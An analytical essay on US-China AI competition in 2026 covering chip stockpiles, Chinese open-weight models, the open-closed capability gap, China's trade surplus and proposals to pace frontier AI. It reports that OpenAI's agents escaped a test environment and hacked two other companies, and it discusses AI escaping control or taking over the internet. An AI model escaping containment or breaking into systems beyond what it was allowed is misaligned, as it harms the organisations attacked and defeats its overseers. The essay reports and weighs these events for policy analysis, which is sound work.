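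Huawei's 910C has a processing score of roughly 12,500, against 15,800 for an H200. If Huawei met its production plan for 2026 and used every die in 910Cs, that year's output would have a combined score of 10 billion. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have a combined score of about 9.5 billion, so Beijing left idle almost as much computing power as China's largest AI chipmaker hoped to produce in a year.

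More money alone won't let Huawei catch up quickly. Its manufacturers can't buy the best lithography machines and don't have enough fast memory. The United States also plans to further restrict sales and maintenance of chipmaking equipment, and factories can't keep old machines running for years without parts and repairs.

This makes the stockpile the clearest test of whether China puts AI first. A government that put AI first and expected the decisive years to come soon would have imported every H200 it could get, as Preston Byrne wants the United States to do. China's choice makes more sense if its leaders expect AI to matter most in the 2030s, or if they think depending on Washington is more dangerous than falling behind for a while. They got good evidence for the second view when the United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and foreign use of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

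### Open-weight models as exports

A Chinese developer that can't get enough chips struggles to serve foreign customers, because every question they ask uses some of the developer's compute. Publishing the model's weights solves this, because customers can then download the model and run it on their own chips.

Suppose 1,000 foreign organisations each want their own copy of Kimi K3, which Moonshot recommends running on at least 64 AI chips. Moonshot would need at least 64,000 chips to host them all, but none if the customers host the model themselves. Many customers will use Nvidia chips that they can buy legally and Moonshot can't, so American export controls do little to limit the spread of Chinese models abroad.

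Low prices attract customers who don't want to run models themselves. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, lists Moonshot's October model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On release, it scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

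Giving AI models away is an unusual trade strategy, because a free download adds nothing to recorded exports. China may still gain in other ways. Programmers abroad learn to use Chinese models, and some will pay for Chinese cloud services. Free models also limit what American companies can charge, and those companies need the revenue to pay for their data centres.

The gains may not last. A user who downloaded Kimi for free can replace it with a better free model next month, and other cloud companies can host Kimi more cheaply than Moonshot does. Moonshot still has to pay to train its next model. Beijing's reported plans to limit foreign access to some leading models suggest that it also worries about giving away too much.

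### Did American controls cause the open models?

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) argue that American restrictions and China's turn to open models are linked. They combine Chinese policy documents, a database of model releases, activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, scientific papers, company affiliations and American patents.

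The study's main test counts *forks*, which are copies of a software project that programmers make in their own GitHub accounts, in the five weeks before and after four American decisions. These were the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. The week before each decision is the baseline. After the decisions, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among developers the study associates with China, and by 0.012 among those it associates with the United States. The Chinese increase is about one extra fork a week for every seven projects.

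Chinese programmers might simply have become more active in general. To allow for this, the study also looks at projects that have nothing to do with language models. If $\Delta$ is the change in forks since the baseline week, it calculates:

$$(\Delta_{\text{China, LLM}} - \Delta_{\text{US, LLM}}) - (\Delta_{\text{China, other}} - \Delta_{\text{US, other}})$$

A general rise in Chinese activity appears in both brackets and cancels out. What remains is the extra Chinese interest in language models.

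This is a reasonable design, but the study infers a programmer's country only from the time of day, counting any fork before 6 pm as Chinese and any later one as American. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time. If the study does too, the "Chinese" group includes forks made during Europe's whole working day and the morning in New York.

The dates of the decisions are also a problem. China's National Day holiday takes up the first week of October, so many Chinese programmers were away during the baseline week for the October 2022 controls. Forks would have risen the following week whatever American policy was. The comparison with other projects removes this effect only if the holiday reduced both kinds of activity equally. The Chinese company DeepSeek also released its widely used V3 model on 26 December 2024, within five weeks of the last decision.

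China's interest in open software also predates the controls. Jin and colleagues themselves trace it to a 2015 internet strategy and the five-year plan that began in 2021. Companies that are behind often give products away to win users, as Meta did with its Llama models, even though nobody had restricted its access to chips.

The study shows when the change happened but not what caused it, and even the timing is uncertain because Jin and colleagues guessed at location. They write only that containment is "associated" with the change. Their explanation is still plausible, since a company that fears losing foreign technology has more reason to build on something it can keep. A stronger test would check whether the Chinese developers that lost the most chips also opened their models the most.

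The study is more useful for showing where the models have spread. American and Chinese researchers mention Chinese open models in their papers at similar rates. American patents, however, mention ChatGPT, Claude and Llama but hardly ever DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen. Jin and colleagues suspect that American companies use Chinese models but avoid naming them in legal documents. Publication delays could explain part of the gap, because the patent office usually publishes applications 18 months after filing.

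Outsiders also improve open models at no cost to the original developer. Among 1,981 American and Chinese models on a public leaderboard, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official releases, especially among small models. But 1,792 of these models were adaptations, and with that many attempts, some will score well by luck or because they were trained for the test.

### How far behind the best closed models?

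The best open-weight models are now Chinese and the best closed models are American, so the gap between open and closed models roughly measures the American lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days open models take to reach scores that closed models reached earlier. On 3 December, he put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind.

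Other methods give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in early 2026 on an index that combines many tests, and a September report by Mozilla, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, gave the same figure. Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026, found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity alone. *How far behind are open models?*, a May post on the forum LessWrong, compared tests with public questions to tests with secret ones.

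| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis scores | About 3 months |
| Epoch, early 2026 | Combined index | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Chinese open-weight models | 4 months |
| Epoch, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| LessWrong post, May 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| LessWrong post, May 2026 | Secret tests | 8–10 months |

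The LessWrong comparison gives reason to distrust the shortest estimates. Developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on test questions that are already on the internet, and this seems to raise open models' scores more than closed models'. But Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after that comparison, so the gap on secret tests may have shrunk.

Even by the longest estimate of the lag, an American company that releases a better model has less than a year to sell it before customers can download something similar. A model six months behind can still threaten security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

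These gaps are a poor measure of self-reliance in chips, because Chinese developers trained many of their models on Nvidia hardware. The American limits on renting this hardware will test how well they can manage without it.

### A record surplus and weak demand at home

The AI boom has widened the US trade deficit and increased China's surplus. China's goods surplus reached $1.16 trillion in the first 11 months of 2026, and ABC News' *China’s trade surplus edges closer to last year’s record* (2026) predicts that the full-year figure will pass the 2025 record of nearly $1.2 trillion. Foreign demand for chips, servers and networking equipment is one reason, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China says 2026 trade surplus surpassed $1 tn in October* (2026).

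Some of this is a windfall. AsiaOne's *China's $1.5t trade surplus raises stakes for Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports that chip exports rose 112.1% in value over those 11 months but only 3.1% in volume. The average price more than doubled (2.121 ÷ 1.031 = 2.06), mainly because data centre builders have caused a worldwide shortage of memory chips. China's export earnings will fall when the shortage ends.

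The rest of the surplus reflects weak demand at home. Consumers spend little and investment has slumped along with the property market, so China saves more than it invests. Domestic car sales fell 23.1% in the year to November, while car exports rose 46.7%. The owner of a sheet-metal factory in Shenzhen said 20 or 30 factories now compete for almost every order, some bidding below cost. His sales have fallen to half their peak, and he wants to sell only abroad.

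Other governments are responding with trade barriers. The European Union limited imports of hybrid cars from 1 December, and the United States has proposed a further tariff of up to 20% on most Chinese goods.

### Does manufacturing help China's AI or hold it back?

An optimist about China's model would say that Chinese factories make what AI data centres need, including transformers, batteries and cooling equipment, and that China can build power plants faster than the United States can approve them. Chinese factories also installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, so they have plenty of machines for AI to run. If Jeffrey Ding is right that countries gain power by spreading a technology widely, a large base of factories and engineers is worth more than a three-month lead in AI models.

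Critics answer that the same system wastes enormous amounts of capital. IMF economists estimated in 2025 that China's industrial policy costs about 4% of GDP a year, or nearly $800 billion, in subsidies, tax breaks, cheap land and cheap loans. They also found that it lowers total factor productivity by about 1.2%, because money goes to favoured companies rather than those that would use it best. Price wars then leave factories with little to spend on AI. The owner in Shenzhen might buy an AI system to cut his costs, or he might equally decide he can't afford one.

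Both sides are right about different parts of Chinese policy. The strongest evidence of waste comes from cars, property and ordinary manufacturing, where China has more capacity than demand. But Chinese factories can't make nearly as many AI chips as customers want. Chip subsidies therefore don't add to a glut, though they can still be wasted, especially where the missing input is a Dutch machine that China can't buy even with subsidies.

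AI also costs China little compared with the rest of its industrial policy. The national chip and AI funds total 404 billion yuan, about 0.3% of one year's GDP, to be spent over many years. Local governments and state banks add more, but probably far less than 4% of GDP. China could therefore shift 1% of GDP a year from industrial subsidies to pensions and health care without cutting either fund. Households would spend more, the trade surplus would shrink, and foreign governments would have less reason to impose tariffs.

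The leadership's attachment to manufacturing as a whole stands in the way. The party's proposals for the five-year plan call for household consumption to make up a larger share of the economy. But in early December 2026 China's leaders again promised to modernise the country's factories and lead a "technological revolution". With exports keeping growth on target, they have shown little urgency about raising consumption.

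## Proposals in 2026 to slow frontier AI

In 2026, many of the people building America's frontier models asked Washington to help them slow down for the sake of safety, while China was holding back its own AI companies to promote self-reliance. A government that values being ahead in itself should refuse the developers' request, but the decision is harder if it wants the lead for security, because slowing down might make the country safer or might let China overtake it.

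### From the July letter to a proposed ban

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web reported 1,134 signatories that day, and IFP, a Washington think tank, later counted more than 1,300. The signatories think AI may soon take over AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control. They asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

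Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed the letter. It is weaker evidence of what ordinary staff think. According to a count reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

The companies say they can't slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which AI might be safer if all the companies slowed together, but any company that slows alone risks losing. A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into two other companies.

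In September, Amodei (2026) cited that incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as one of two reasons for slowing down. He feared that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The other reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, having democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and seeking coordination with China while keeping export controls.

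On 30 November he turned this into an outline for legislation with five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
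- A much more capable model couldn't help improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- The government would block models that reached set levels of capability without matching gains in safety.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. Parekh reports that the company has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

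The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban AI far more capable than people and systems that have listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development. The magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would also ban existing systems. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

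### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry has shaped the rules for its own benefit. Critics had already made the same charge against the July letter, and The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) adds the complaint that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

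Anthropic has an interest in a slowdown. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Rules that hold every company to the same pace help the one in front, and large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delays, so investors apparently didn't expect the delays to hurt it much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

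Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they wouldn't burden a small start-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws and saying that obeying the new rules shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points. Sacks's charge is a good reason for Congress to get its advice from people other than Amodei, but it doesn't show that a waiting period is a bad idea.

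Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them. The November plan partly addresses this objection by giving the government power to block training.

Others think the plan is far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) supposes that AI is six model generations away from escaping human control. Six 14-day waits would then delay disaster by 84 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do.

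### A lead as time to spend

If American companies are six months ahead and pause development for three, they are still ahead and have had three months to study their models and fix the problems they find. On this view, a country can use part of its lead to work on safety. IFP makes this argument, saying that a longer lead would let American companies move compute from automated research to safety work.

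Let $L$ be the lead in months and $d$ the delay that each wait causes. If the rival doesn't slow down, the lead after $n$ waits is

$$L - nd$$

Assume the worst case, in which a 90-day wait delays the leader by the full three months:

| Lead at the start | After one wait | After two waits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Level | 3 months behind |
| 6 months | 3 months ahead | Level |
| 8 months | 5 months ahead | 2 months ahead |

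A country with a six-month lead could wait three months once and stay ahead, or twice and end up level. A three-month lead would be gone after one wait. IFP puts the American lead at about eight months, which would cover two waits but not three. The waits for Häggström's six generations would total 18 months. A pause with no end date, as in the Sanders bill, would use up any lead unless China paused too.

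A wait probably delays AI progress by less than its own length, because a company can keep doing research with its older models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the total effect of applying a 60–90 day wait to every improvement from January 2027. Full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and AI able to do nearly all office work would come 3.5 to 5 months later. A six-month lead is longer than either delay, but a three-month lead is longer than only the first. These are middle estimates from a very uncertain model, and they are awkward for Amodei because if the waits use up little of a lead, they also do little to slow AI down.

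If the leader sells its new model at once and a rival reproduces the model's abilities in two months by training on its outputs, the rival can use its copy for AI research a month before the leader's own wait ends. A rival that only copies can't overtake the leader, since it has nothing newer to copy. It would catch up during each wait and fall behind again afterwards. A rival that copies quickly and also does strong research of its own is more worrying. Against such a rival, the leader might have to guard the weights against theft and keep its new model off the market during the wait, which would cost it revenue.

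This is why Amodei and IFP both want tighter chip controls as a condition for slowing down. IFP thinks policy could extend the American lead to more than two years in the best case. It says that preventing copying would add about seven months, based on an industry estimate, and that a much larger advantage in compute would add "several months". The current lead is eight months, so the total reaches two years only if "several" means at least nine.

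China might be willing to slow down somewhat. Lawfare notes that China already makes developers register generative models before offering them to the public, and that more than 700 had been registered by the end of 2025. Beijing has also kept its companies from importing the best chips they could get. But neither policy aims to slow research, and China could drop either one if it saw a chance to take the lead.

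People who accept the argument still disagree about how much time safety work needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, far longer than America's lead, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If he is right, no realistic lead is long enough, and an agreement with China is essential.

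They also disagree about when to slow down. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of that period was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn more about future dangers from more capable models, which favours slowing down later. But if AI speeds up its own development, a month's delay late on gives up a much larger advantage in capability than a month's delay early on. A government might also want to keep part of its lead in case a rival is closer than it seems.

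Slowing the best models needn't mean giving up other kinds of AI leadership. IFP suggests companies could move compute and staff from the riskiest automated research to serving customers and building applications. American models would then improve more slowly but reach more people, and American companies might gain market share. Mark Beall (2025) made a similar distinction in testimony to the House of Representatives. He wanted America to win the commercial race and sell its AI stack around the world, but said the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived". He suggested talks with Beijing about superintelligence alone.

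### Does racing without safeguards help the leader?

The stock-of-time argument treats safety as something a country buys with its lead. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that a country which drops its safeguards to stay ahead makes itself less secure even if it wins. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". He says it makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, if safety rules slow companies down significantly, and if getting there first brings more security than the haste takes away. He rejects all three, and sets out the damage to security over three periods:

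| Period | Main danger | Safeguards that deregulation removes |
|---|---|---|
| Near term | Cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation | Labels showing where content came from, disclosure rules, legal liability |
| Medium term | Small groups use AI to make biological weapons | Screening of DNA orders, risk tests of models, legal liability |
| Long term | Companies release AI that nobody can control | The means of keeping powerful AI under human control |

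The leading country faces these dangers too. An American model without safeguards can help someone attack an American hospital, and an AI that escapes control in California endangers Californians first.

The long-term step in the argument can be strong even if disaster is unlikely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing raises a country's chance of winning a $10 trillion prize by 10 percentage points, an expected gain of $1 trillion. If racing also raises the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by one percentage point, the expected loss is $1 trillion, which cancels the gain. Someone who thinks racing doesn't increase the risk will reject this step, and nobody can yet measure how much it does.

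The medium-term step is the weakest, because it fits badly with Abiri's claim that AI spreads quickly. If a foreign open-weight model can do whatever an American model could do eight months earlier, American safeguards keep a dangerous ability from attackers for only about eight months. IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left the United States about four months to prepare its computer systems. Safeguards on models therefore help mainly by giving defenders time, which is worth little if they don't use it. The spread of AI weakens the screening of DNA orders much less, because a company can refuse a dangerous order whichever country's model designed it.

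Abiri's evidence about the lead is also weaker than it looks. He cites a ranking based on users' preferences, in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. At that rate the gap would have closed by the summer of 2025, yet most estimates in 2026 still put Chinese models several months behind. On one test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year, but scores on such tests bunch together as models approach the maximum. A lead of a few months can last for years if the leader keeps improving its models. Abiri grants that even a temporary lead might justify the sacrifice if it brought a decisive advantage.

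He argues that well-designed rules often help companies innovate, because clear rules reduce uncertainty. That might be true of the risk assessments and testing in Amodei's plan, but the compulsory 90-day wait is meant to slow companies down, so its supporters have to show that the delay does more good than harm.

### What governments have agreed

The Trump administration and several AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. In January, anyone can ask each company whether it has an auditor,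 but what the auditor is allowed to see matters more. Karpf's objection about penalties also applies to the accord, as it does to any voluntary promise.

The United States and China have agreed on less, and nothing either side has published commits it to slow down. After the September summit in Washington, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November Trump said he and Xi had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but he gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) notes in *The AI arms race has a new front*. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement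 from the talks.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes that the compact cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Whether it slows AI will depend on whether the United States and China sign it and whether the independent checks can be enforced.

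An agreement to slow down would be hard to verify. Satellites and heat sensors can help find large data centres, and sales records can help trace chips, but none of these can show whether a chip is serving customers or training a more dangerous model. IFP says that most promising technologies for checking this haven't become working prototypes. It recommends building a data centre whose activity outsiders can verify, and paying rival teams to cheat on mock agreements so that developers can find the weaknesses. Even good equipment couldn't monitor a data centre that a government had kept secret, so intelligence agencies would have to look for those.

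A waiting period would be easier to verify in the United States than in China. Evaluators inside Anthropic or OpenAI could check which models the company's researchers use and when, so the United States could enforce a waiting period on its own companies long before it could confirm that China was observing one.
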